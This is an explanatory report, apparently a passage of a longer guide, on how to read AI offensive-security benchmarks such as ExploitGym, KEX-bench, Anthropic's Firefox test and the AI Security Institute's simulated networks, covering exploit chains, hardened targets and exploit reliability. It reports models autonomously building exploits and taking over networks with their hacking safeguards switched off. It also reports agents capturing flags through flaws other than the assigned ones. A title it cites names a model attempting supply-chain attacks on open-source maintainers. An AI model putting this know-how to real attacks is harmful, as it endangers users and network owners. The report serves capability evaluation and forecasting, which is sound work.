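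People who know an exploit well can also disagree about how many flaws it uses, even when they agree on what it achieved. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest held in May 2026, the researcher Orange Tsai won $175,000 for escaping the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. Tsai built the exploit without AI, and it did not rely on memory corruption. The organisers credited it with four logic flaws. In *The Last Proof of Human Craft*, Tsai (2026) counts five, plus two ordinary Windows features that the attack relied on.

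The number of flaws in a chain does not show how far the attack went. Anthropic's Chrome chain used one more flaw than XBOW's, but both crossed the same two boundaries because the extra flaw only helped to defeat address randomisation. A longer chain may mean that the target had more mitigations or that the attacker found less powerful flaws.

Counting boundaries makes sense for a forecast about harm, because the owner of a FreeBSD server loses just as much whether the attacker used one flaw or five. The number of stages matters for judging what a model can do, since joining several exploits takes planning that a single powerful flaw may not require. People who ask whether AI can build a full chain often want to know about both harm and capability, but a one-flaw takeover is a full chain if we count boundaries and not if we count stages. The simplest remedy is to state in the forecast whether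 such a takeover counts.

### Exploit chains and network attack chains

Anthropic uses "attack chain" for its October exploits, and Cheng and colleagues describe combining primitives into "end-to-end attack chains". Both mean an exploit chain in the sense used here. Elsewhere in security, "attack chain" means the whole course of an intrusion into an organisation.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gets in, establishes a lasting presence, obtains passwords or other credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally achieves the objective, typically control of the whole network. Booz Allen concludes that a leading AI model can now carry out this full "cyber kill chain" on its own against a real network. This is a different achievement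 from building a full exploit chain, though the two are easy to confuse.

An intruder may complete all seven stages without writing a new exploit, by using stolen passwords, badly configured servers and flaws for which exploits already exist. By contrast, a full Chrome chain gives an attacker control of one person's account on one computer, which is little more than the first step in an attack on a company. Anthropic says that a real campaign using known flaws also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

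The best-known test of the longer kind of chain comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

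In later tests, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to MindStudio's *AISI's Last Ones Benchmark*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to the news site tokenfeed.

Success on The Last Ones shows that a model can sustain a long operation and use what it learns on one machine to attack the next. It is much weaker evidence that the model can defeat a well-protected product. The institute had planted a route through the network and gave the model access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. An attacker targeting Chrome has no planted route to find and must get past defenses that Google's engineers have spent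 years building.

The institute's next major result narrows that difference. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 11 successes in 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost per success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

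According to Thesis9, the institute saw both models do original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this before in its simulated networks. This is closer to the work an exploit chain requires, so Zero Energy is much better evidence of exploit-building ability than The Last Ones. But the measured result is control of a network, which a model could gain through a series of weak settings without escaping a sandbox. A forecaster would therefore need to know which weaknesses the models used before counting any of these runs as a full exploit chain.

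OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. XBOW's researchers used the same model to build their Chrome chain, so failure at one task is a poor guide to what a model can help people achieve at the other. The comparison doesn't show that networks are harder than browsers, because the researchers directed the model's work throughout, while in Zero Energy it worked alone.

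A configuration mistake in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the network. The institute plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so it can measure breaking in separately from what comes afterwards.

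## Patched and protected targets

A full chain is much less alarming if it works only on an old version of a product with some of its defences switched off. AI developers often call a target "hardened" to say that theirs was a tougher test. The word can mean that the software is up to date or that its defences are on. People also use it loosely for tests in which the model wasn't given help, such as an input that triggers the flaw.

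A target can be hardened in one way but not in others. ExploitBench leaves V8's usual defences on, but it uses old copies of V8 and gives the agent the fix for each flaw. In the FreeBSD attack from April, Mythos Preview had to find the flaw itself and no fix existed, but the code it attacked had hardly any mitigations.

Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits in their April post ran "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". That can be true of FreeBSD, since a system with few defences can have all of them enabled, but not of the Firefox test in the same post, which left out most of the browser's defences.

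### Two meanings of "patched"

A vulnerability is patched once the software's maker has fixed it, and a computer is patched once its owner has installed the available fixes. An exploit for a patched vulnerability works only on computers that haven't received the fix. Exploiting a patched computer requires a flaw that those fixes don't remove.

Suppose version 8 of Alder, the invented browser, has a flaw that version 9 fixes. An exploit for that flaw works on version 8 but not on version 9, so people who keep their browsers updated are safe from it. A reader who hears that "AI exploited a patched flaw in Alder" could easily think those people are at risk. Attacking users of version 9 would require a flaw that is still present in that version.

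A flaw exploited in fully updated software is usually a zero-day, but it doesn't have to be. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their source code before they ship it to users. In the meantime, a fully updated browser contains a flaw that anyone can study. A forecast that specifies "the latest stable release" could therefore come true through an n-day, unless it also requires a zero-day.

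Definitions of an n-day also differ on this point. Carlini and colleagues describe n-days as bugs that are known but not yet widely patched, so their definition depends on how many users have installed a fix. Epoch AI describes them as bugs that already have a patch, whether or not users have installed it. A bug that every user has patched is therefore an n-day only under Epoch AI's definition.

A flaw can also go from unpatched to patched between two tests. Opus 4.6 found the crashes used in the Firefox test while they were still unfixed. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148 before Anthropic turned them into a standard test, so the models attacked Firefox 147.

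Updates can determine whether an attack succeeds. Anthropic let outside organisations test an early version of Mythos Preview before its release. According to Anthropic's system card, the model was very good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws or configuration mistakes. It found no new way to escape in a harder test with a properly configured sandbox and modern patches.

Carlini and colleagues report some success against software they call "fully patched". They ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. On ten targets, it gained control over which instruction the program would run next. Opus 4.6 didn't get that far on any. These ten results are more impressive than n-day exploits because the model had to find flaws that were still unfixed. But the fully patched programs may not have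 had every mitigation on, and the post doesn't list the settings.

### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym is the most useful public test for separating a model's skill from the strength of the target's defences, because it can run the same task with the defences on or off. Wang and colleagues built it from 898 real, already-fixed vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

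For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't receive the fix. It has two hours and one attempt to turn the triggering input into an exploit that runs code on a separate target machine.

The target holds a secret value, called a flag, that the agent's normal permissions don't let it read. The test generates a new flag each time, so the agent can't know it beforehand. To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, and another AI agent, acting as judge, must decide from the record of the attempt that the exploit used the flaw supplied in the task.

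Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences off. They turned off address randomisation for ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel. Ordinary programs also had no stack canaries, V8 had no walled-off region for the page's objects, and the kernel had no restriction on a feature that lets ordinary users reach more of its code.

Some conditions stayed the same in both settings. The V8 tasks use a stand-alone copy of the engine, so an exploit there doesn't take over a browser, even with the defences on. In the kernel tasks, the agent's program always starts inside a sandbox that the exploit has to break out of.

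With the defences off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. The models may not have been tested under the same conditions. Cheng and colleagues say every model had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file.

The percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. AI agents solved 239 tasks across all the reported runs, some of which lasted up to six hours, so at least that many are possible. In the longer runs, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped making progress after 30 minutes.

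### Switching the defences on

Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at first and how many it solved again.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
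| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Mythos Preview went from solving about a third more tasks than GPT-5.5 to solving more than twice as many. The remaining gap comes almost equally from ordinary programs and V8, where Mythos Preview solved 42 tasks again in total and GPT-5.5 solved 13. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel in both settings, although the numbers there are small, so these results don't show that either model is better at attacking protected software in general.

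The defences stopped one of GPT-5.4's V8 exploits. The triggering input crashed only a special build for developers and produced a harmless error message on the normal build. With the defences off, GPT-5.4 identified the underlying flaw, found a way to make it corrupt the normal build's behaviour, and eventually ran its own code. It could no longer do so once the defences were back on. Wang and colleagues traced the failure to particular steps in the exploit that the defences blocked.

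Two weaknesses distort the results of the rerun in different ways. First, the rerun left out every task that a model had failed with the defences off. Mythos Preview had attempted each of its 741 excluded tasks only once, and it might have solved some of them on a second attempt, even with the defences on. The figure of 45 is therefore a minimum for the whole set, and reporting it as a score of 5% would be a mistake.

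Second, some of the drop may come from luck. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, it will solve about 100 on the first try. If it then repeats only those 100, it will solve about 50, even though the tasks haven't changed. A useless defence switched on between the two rounds could seem to have stopped half the attacks. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues would have needed to repeat the solved tasks with the defences still off, and they don't report doing so.

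Luck is unlikely to explain most of the fall from 369 successes to 69, but the true effect of the defences could be noticeably smaller than that drop. It's also unclear from the published totals which defence stopped which exploit. In some kernel tasks, the restriction on ordinary users may have made the flaw impossible to reach, in which case the agent's failure isn't evidence of a lack of skill.

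### Captured flags and intended flaws

With the defences off, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for only 157 tasks, because in the other 69 cases it ran code on the target by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them this way, leaving it with credit for 120 tasks. The two models were therefore almost level at running code on the target through any flaw, but much further apart at exploiting the assigned one.

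Wang and colleagues read some of these attempts and found that the agent usually noticed a more powerful flaw near the supplied one and switched to it. Less often, it decided the supplied flaw was useless and searched elsewhere in the program, sometimes with a fuzzer.

The lower number, which counts only exploits of the intended flaw, gives a fairer comparison between models, even though an attacker would use any flaw that works. The targets are old versions, which still contain many flaws that their developers have since fixed. Some of those flaws are easy to exploit, and the model may have memorized them from its training data. The lower number is also more useful to defenders who want to know how dangerous a particular bug is.

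The flag count is the better guide to what could happen to someone who hasn't updated their software for a long time, but it poorly predicts attacks on an updated computer, where the easy alternatives may be gone.

The judge's accuracy also affects the lower number. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One, based on GPT-5.5, agreed with the experts every time. The other, based on Opus 4.6, made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Opus judge assessed Mythos Preview's attempts. At its error rate in this small sample, about five of the 157 successes may not deserve credit.

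### The Firefox test

Anthropic's Firefox test also starts from known crashes. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 produced two.

In each attempt, the model received all 50 categories of crash and was told to start from a particular one. The target was Firefox's script engine without the process sandbox or other layered defences, so a working exploit would still have left an attacker confined in the real browser. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a web page's script can't normally do. Anthropic gave half credit when the model gained some control but couldn't run code. Mythos Preview earned half credit in another 29 attempts.

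The total of 181 counts successful attempts, not distinct vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. When Anthropic ran a version of the test without those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

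Part of the skill in this test is choosing which bugs to work on, whereas ExploitGym tells the agent which flaw to use. Mythos Preview repeatedly picked the two most promising bugs from a long list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better after Anthropic removed those two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet recognised that the bugs were promising but couldn't exploit them, and that removing them led it to explore bugs it could handle.

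### What the attacker is told

Tests that use equally old software with the same defences can still differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what information the agent receives at the start. The table lists each kind of information separately, although most tests supply several at once. The example in the last row is FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular. It uses current, off-the-shelf products and gives the model a goal without telling it where to look, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

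| Information supplied | What it removes from the task | What the agent still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Working out how the product functions from its compiled form | Find a flaw, trigger it and exploit it | Anthropic's searches for zero-days |
| The patch | Searching the whole product for a flaw | Work out how to trigger the flaw, then exploit it | ExploitBench |
| A triggering input | Finding a flaw and working out how to reach it | Turn the failure into control | ExploitGym, the Firefox test |
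| Nothing beyond the product and a goal | Nothing | Understand the product, then find, trigger and exploit a flaw | FrontierCyber |

Supplying source code makes a test less realistic only if the real product's code is secret, and anyone can download the code for Linux or Chromium. For closed products, secrecy gives less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then search it for flaws. They say this led to exploits for closed-source browsers and operating systems.

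A test that supplies the patch can realistically measure attacks on people who are slow to update, but not attacks on fully updated software, where the flaw is already fixed. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded with more than half of them. For the exploits the researchers describe in detail, it started with little more than the flaw's catalogue number and a reference to the fix. Those exploits needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so even someone slow to update might have been safe.

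A triggering input probably helps agents the most. In KEX-bench, agents had the patch in both settings, and adding a triggering input roughly tripled their successes.

### Later scores

ExploitGym scores have risen quickly since May. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and Anthropic's own Firefox test.

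Astra's 42.4% can't be compared directly with the 17% that Mythos Preview scored four months earlier, because the test had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer version with 869 tasks, in which the agent works offline. OpenAI also replaced the two-hour limit with a limit on how much text the model could produce.

GPT-5.5's results show how much such changes might matter. It solved 13.4% of the tasks in the original paper. By the time OpenAI announced a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the ordinary model's score had almost doubled to 25.95%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Comparing Astra with Sol is safer because OpenAI tested both itself.

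OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test which mitigations were on. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) calls ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more protections on and supplies less information. That suggests OpenAI ran ExploitGym with at least some defences off, as Wang and colleagues did in their main test. Astra's 42.4% is therefore probably not the share of these flaws that it could exploit on a normally protected system.

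### Whether tests with the defences off mislead

People browse the web with full browsers and address randomisation, so a high score against a bare script engine without it can exaggerate the danger to real users. The ExploitGym rerun supports this concern, since more than four in five successes disappeared and four of the seven models lost all of theirs. An exploit written for an unprotected program may also depend on shortcuts that the defences remove, as GPT-5.4's did, in which case small additions won't make it work.

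ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so even a perfect score doesn't measure whether an agent can find its own way into a deployed browser, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out. A model that finds real flaws may still be unable to exploit them. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the faulty code may not run in the product as people use it, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

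Tests with the defences off are still useful because they isolate the skill of turning a flaw into control. This skill doesn't always improve at the same rate as the ability to find flaws. Anthropic says that Opus 5 got better at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If Wang and colleagues had run only the protected version, five of the seven models would probably have scored close to zero, making it hard to compare them.

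Tests on unprotected targets can also give early warning that later models may get past the defences. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks with the defences off and only three of those with them on, but its successor, GPT-5.5, solved 21 with them on. The three models that did best without defences also ranked in the same order with them.

The more work defences add for a capable model, the less a result against an unprotected target predicts the result against a protected one. OpenAI's test of Astra against an unnamed browser gives the most direct evidence. Astra had to find its own flaws, and after 29 hours it had a chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then realised that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. The added protections delayed the attack but didn't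 prevent it. This is a single case, though, and OpenAI hasn't named the protections.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between defences that make exploitation tedious and defences that put up a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken, since a model can do tedious work quickly. They count address randomisation as a hard barrier, but they report nearly a dozen Linux exploits in which Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws, in at least one case using one of them to defeat randomisation. Such a barrier forces the attacker to find another flaw, which takes less effort as models improve.

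In outside testing, Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, and its successful attacks included zero-days in browsers and phones, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, describes the browser that Astra broke into as hardened. Irregular may have used a stricter standard, or Astra may have needed more time or a different setup. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI is withholding the browser's name and detailed configuration to protect users. A forecast can avoid this uncertainty by specifying the stable release on the day of the attack, with default settings, instead of a "hardened" target.

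## Reliability of the exploit and of the agent that wrote it

Even when everyone agrees on the target, a success rate can mean either the agent success rate, which is how often fresh runs produce a working exploit, or the reliability of one finished exploit. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview had an agent success rate of 72.4%. An example of reliability is the Chrome sandbox escape that a researcher who goes by Micky sent Google in 2025, which worked 70–80% of the time, according to Kovacs in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*.

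The Firefox result doesn't show how often any one of Mythos Preview's exploits would work if launched again, and Micky's figure doesn't show how many drafts failed before one worked.

An agent with a low success rate can still produce a reliable exploit. If one run in ten succeeds, the attacker can discard the nine failures and copy the working exploit for free. In ExploitBench's main set of runs, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, so ten runs would cost about $2,000. The attacker must be able to tell which run succeeded, but that's usually easy with a private copy of the target to test on.

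Conversely, an agent might write an exploit on every run, but each exploit might work only one time in five. That agent would score well on many tests but be of little use to an attacker who gets one chance at a victim.

To judge how much danger a particular exploit poses, you need to know how reliably it works. Forecasting how many newly published flaws attackers will exploit requires the agent's success rate and the cost of a run. The benchmarks described so far mostly give figures for the agent, and readers often mistake its success rate for the reliability of the exploits it writes.

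### The arithmetic of stages and runs

Suppose an attack on Alder has three stages, all of which have to work. The exploit for the script engine works 90% of the time, the one for the inner boundary 90% and the one for the outer boundary 75%. If the stages are independent, the chain works 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.75 of the time, or about 61%, which is lower than the rate of the weakest stage. For the chain to work 90% of the time, each stage would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

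Running an agent repeatedly raises the chance of success, because only one run has to succeed. If runs are independent, an agent with a 30% success rate fails five times in a row 0.7⁵ of the time, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one success. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and needs 22 runs to get above 90%.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue. All three stages of the Alder chain might fail on the same machines, for example those short of memory. If the failures overlapped completely, the chain would work 75% of the time. If they never overlapped, it would work only 55% of the time. An early stage can also damage the browser's state, so that a later stage works less often than it did when tested alone. The safest way to measure a chain's reliability is to launch the whole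 chain many times.

An agent's average success rate can be hard to interpret because some tasks are usually much harder than others. A rate of 30% could mean that the agent has a 30% chance on every task, or that it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest. In the second case, the agent would not solve any more tasks with more runs.

### Repeated runs on KEX-bench

KEX-bench, the test of exploit primitives in operating system kernels, shows both patterns. Jang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on all the tasks five more times, giving it a working proof of concept for each flaw. The fourth row of the table shows how many tasks the agent would have solved at least once if all tasks had been equally hard and all runs independent.

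| | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 25 | 20 |
| Tasks solved in each of the five runs | 10, 10, 8, 10, 13 | 5, 6, 5, 3, 5 |
| Mean success rate | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once, if equally hard | about 23 | about 15 |
| Tasks actually solved at least once | 21 | 7 |

The simple calculation is nearly right on Linux. The agent solved well under half of the tasks in a typical run but solved 21 of the 25 at least once, so an attacker who ran it five times would have had a primitive for most of these flaws.

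On Windows, the calculation is wrong by a factor of two. All 24 successes came from the same seven tasks, which the agent solved in 69% of its attempts. It failed all 65 attempts at the other 13. The 24% average may therefore not be close to the success rate on any single Windows task. Some of the 13 may still be solvable, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

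Allowing the agent more tool calls didn't help much either. Jang and colleagues took five Windows tasks that it had failed after a lot of effort, doubled the limit to 600 calls and told it to persist. It solved one, on call 317, and reached the new limit without solving the other four.

The repeated runs also show how much a single score depends on luck. The same agent and model solved 12 of the 25 Linux tasks in the main test and between 8 and 13 in the five later runs. OpenCode, another agent, solved 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its only run, so comparing that score with the 12 from the main test can't show which combination is better.

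The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Jang and colleagues put the Windows success rate between 17% and 31%, with 95% confidence, when they considered only the variation between runs. The range widened to between 9% and 41% when they also allowed for the chance that the benchmark had contained different tasks of the same kind. The wider range is the better guide to how the agent would do on next year's flaws, though even that assumes they will resemble the ones in the benchmark.

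### What counts as a success

ExploitGym and the main KEX-bench test are single-attempt tests, meaning each agent gets one run at each task. During a KEX-bench run, the agent can submit many programs, and it succeeds if any of them passes, even if that program fails when run again. The score is a fair measure of how often an agent succeeds in one session, but it is little evidence of how reliably the exploit works.

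In a best-of-several test, a task counts as solved if any run solves it. ExploitBench counts the best of three runs, and Lee and Brumley list CyberGym's rule as the best of 30. An agent with a 5% chance at a task has a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent runs. Scores under this rule are a reasonable guide to what a patient attacker could achieve, but they aren't comparable with single-attempt scores.

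On the 18 ExploitBench bugs where Mythos Preview ran its own code, the median was two successful runs out of three. If the average was close to the median, a single run at each bug would have produced about 12 exploits instead of 18. Counting a bug as exploited if any run succeeds also hides differences between models. On one bug, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's own command-line tool, succeeded in one, but both get the same credit.

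The second set of runs, which included reminders, also indicates how much results vary. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs in that set. Anthropic's combined total for both sets is 21, so the model must have succeeded on 13 bugs in both. In the second set, it therefore failed in all three runs on five of the original 18 bugs and succeeded on three new ones. The reminders may have caused some of these changes, but results on bugs near the limit of a model's ability would be expected to vary like this anyway.

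### Agreement across randomised rounds

ExploitBench also tests the exploit itself, since a submission earns credit only if it passes all three randomised rounds. Lee and Brumley say that this should make the credited exploits reliable, but that it also denies credit to some that work only occasionally.

This is right for one submission, but the agent can keep submitting. The table shows how repeated submissions affect the rule, assuming that the rounds are independent and the exploit stays the same.

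| How often the exploit works | Chance of passing in one submission | Chance of passing at least once in ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 24% |
| 50% | 13% | 74% |
| 80% | 51% | over 99% |
| 90% | 73% | over 99% |

An exploit that works half the time would probably fail on its first submission and pass by its tenth. The run ends as soon as a submission earns credit for code execution, so the grader never tests whether the exploit would pass again. There's no sign that agents deliberately take advantage of this, and an agent with an unreliable exploit might well improve it instead of resubmitting it unchanged. Still, a pass on ExploitBench is better evidence that an exploit isn't a fluke than that it works nearly every time.

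Three launches are also too few to establish high reliability. An exploit that works 37% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all three, if the launches are independent. To show with 95% confidence that an exploit works at least 90% of the time, a tester would need 29 successes in a row.

### How reliable an exploit has to be

Google paid the researcher Micky $250,000, its maximum for a Chrome sandbox escape, for an exploit that Micky said failed at least one time in five. Cimpanu (2025), in *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*, places the flaw in the component that Chrome's internal processes use to communicate. Micky demonstrated the escape by opening the calculator. Google asked for a "reliable exploit" in its rules at the time but gave no percentage.

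The 70–80% success rate probably covers only part of an attack. In setting its maximum reward, Google assumed that the attacker had already taken over the process that displays the page, and it paid extra for a report that included that step. If two earlier stages each worked 90% of the time, the full chain would work about 57–65% of the time.

Google sets numerical thresholds for reliability in its exploit contests. In v8CTF, the contest for exploits against V8, an exploit had to succeed at least 80% of the time and run in under five minutes on average, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome's V8 engine, Google Cloud's KVM*. In kernelCTF, a similar contest for the Linux kernel, Google added a $10,000 bonus to a base reward of $21,337 if the exploit worked in 90% of runs. On a version of the kernel with experimental defences, it accepted any exploit that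 worked at least 70% of the time and clearly got past those defences. One of the defences relied on chance, so an attacker could sometimes have beaten it by luck.

By these standards, Micky's exploit would have met the lowest threshold, been borderline for v8CTF and not qualified for the kernel bonus. But Google set the thresholds to decide which exploits to pay for, and how reliable an attacker needs an exploit to be depends on what happens when an attempt fails.

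If a failed attempt does nothing, the attacker can try again. If the tries are independent, an exploit that works 75% of the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding within two tries and about a 98% chance within three. A malicious web page might be able to repeat such an attack without the visitor noticing.

If a failed attempt causes a visible crash, the attacker may or may not get another chance. Someone whose browser tab crashes will often reload the page, which starts the attack again. A failed attack on a kernel can crash the whole machine, and if that machine is a server, its administrator may investigate the sudden restart.

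Detection is the worst outcome for the attacker, especially with a zero-day. A crash report could lead the software's maker to the flaw, and the exploit would then stop working against everyone who installs the fix. Suppose a spy agency attacks 20 people once each. If its exploit works 75% of the time, it has a 0.3% chance of succeeding all 20 times. At 99%, the chance is 82%. An attacker using an n-day has less to lose because the flaw is already public. A criminal who attacks everyone visiting a popular website may not mind failing a quarter of the time.

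In most AI tests, failures have almost no consequences for the agent. KEX-bench gives the agent a clean virtual machine for each Linux attempt and lets it restore the Windows machine after a crash. This is realistic for an attacker developing an exploit in private, but it gives the agent little reason to prefer an exploit that fails quietly over one that crashes the machine.

### Getting from working to reliable

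A first working exploit may need a lot more work before anyone can rely on it. In *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif describes a 2026 attack on Chrome that it built with AI models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack used five flaws to get from a web page into Chrome's graphics process, which has more privileges than the page's process but is still restricted. The team had the complete chain working on Windows in early May, but it failed too often. After a couple of weeks of tuning on and off, it worked nearly every time.

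The AI models did most of this tuning, while the researchers set the target and tested whether the models had met it. The result supports the expectation that AI will make exploits reliable, since tuning is repetitive and an agent can check its progress by launching the exploit again. Benchmarks that stop at the first success don't measure this ability.

People can reach the same level of reliability without AI. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, a talk from the South Korean university KAIST, describes an exploit for a known V8 flaw that ran code nearly 100% of the time. The exploit was the second valid entry in v8CTF. It is therefore reasonable to require high reliability from an AI-built exploit, at least against the script engine alone.

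### Other versions and other machines

Calif names one build of Windows 11 and one version of V8 as its test environment, so its reliability figure of nearly 100% may not hold on others. An exploit often depends on exactly where a program keeps certain data, and a routine update can move that data.

If an exploit works 95% of the time on one version of Alder and never on any other, and 60% of users have that version, a single attempt will work on 57% of users. Retrying won't help with the 40% who have other versions, because the exploit will fail every time.

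Google's kernel contest treated the latest long-term release, the version with experimental defences and the kernels from its own cloud service as separate targets. It asked for separate exploit files for each version, even when the flaw was the same. It also withheld the reliability bonus if the organisers had to give the exploit the kernel's memory address. An exploit that works 90% of the time when given the address may be useless to an attacker who cannot find it.

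Lee and Brumley explicitly exclude this kind of reliability from ExploitBench. Their grader always uses the same build of V8 for a given bug, and they warn against reading the scores as real-world success rates. An attacker may not know which version a victim is running, and a browser that has been open all day has messier memory than a freshly started test program.

An exploit that breaks with every update may still be useful to an attacker whose agent can repair it before the next update arrives. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, took 12 hours to adapt its browser chain to the official stable release.

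## Suggestion, co-piloting, supervised agents and unassisted operation

GPT-6 Astra spent those 12 hours adapting its browser chain because OpenAI's experts had noticed a problem with the target and asked it to. Forecasters might disagree about whether to call the result autonomous, because Astra built the exploit but people changed the goal partway through.

Four degrees of human involvement cover most cases. In suggestion, the model gives advice or code when asked, and a human chooses and carries out every step. In co-piloting, the human and the model share the work, and the human decides what to do next. A supervised agent chooses and carries out the steps while a human watches and can approve, correct or redirect its work. In unassisted operation, once the goal and tools are set, no human input affects the work until the model delivers the result.

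| Degree | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out | What happens if the human leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The human | The human | The work stops at once |
| Co-piloting | The human | Both | The model finishes its current task, then the work stops |
| Supervised agent | The model, unless the human overrules it | The model | The work continues until the model needs approval or gets stuck |
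| Unassisted operation | The model | The model | Nothing changes |

The last column is the easiest to check, since a tester can simply leave.

### One crash, handled four ways

Suppose a researcher has a web page that crashes the script engine in Alder, the invented browser, and wants an exploit that runs code there.

With suggestion, a researcher describes a crash to a chatbot, which explains the likely cause and offers code. The researcher decides whether to believe the explanation, runs the code, studies the result and works out what to ask next.

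In co-piloting, the researcher gives the model a test copy of Alder, asks it to find out exactly why the page crashes, and meanwhile looks into something else. After reading the model's report, the researcher decides to get a controlled write next and gives the model part of that work.

With a supervised agent, the researcher asks for a working exploit and watches the model plan and run its own experiments. Two hours in, the researcher sees that the model is pursuing an idea that could never work in the real browser and tells it to stop. The model then picks another idea.

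In unassisted operation, the researcher makes the same request, goes home, and returns to find either an exploit or a report of failure.

The finished exploit could be identical in all four cases, so only a record of the work can show which one took place. For example, Carlini and colleagues report that an outside security company had already got the older model Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw from April, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw without any guidance after the initial request.

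### Scales for submarines, cars and software

Engineers graded how work is divided between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels, from a human doing everything to a machine completing the whole task alone. They didn't expect to reach the top level soon, and recommended modest computer assistance that left at least the higher-level planning to people.

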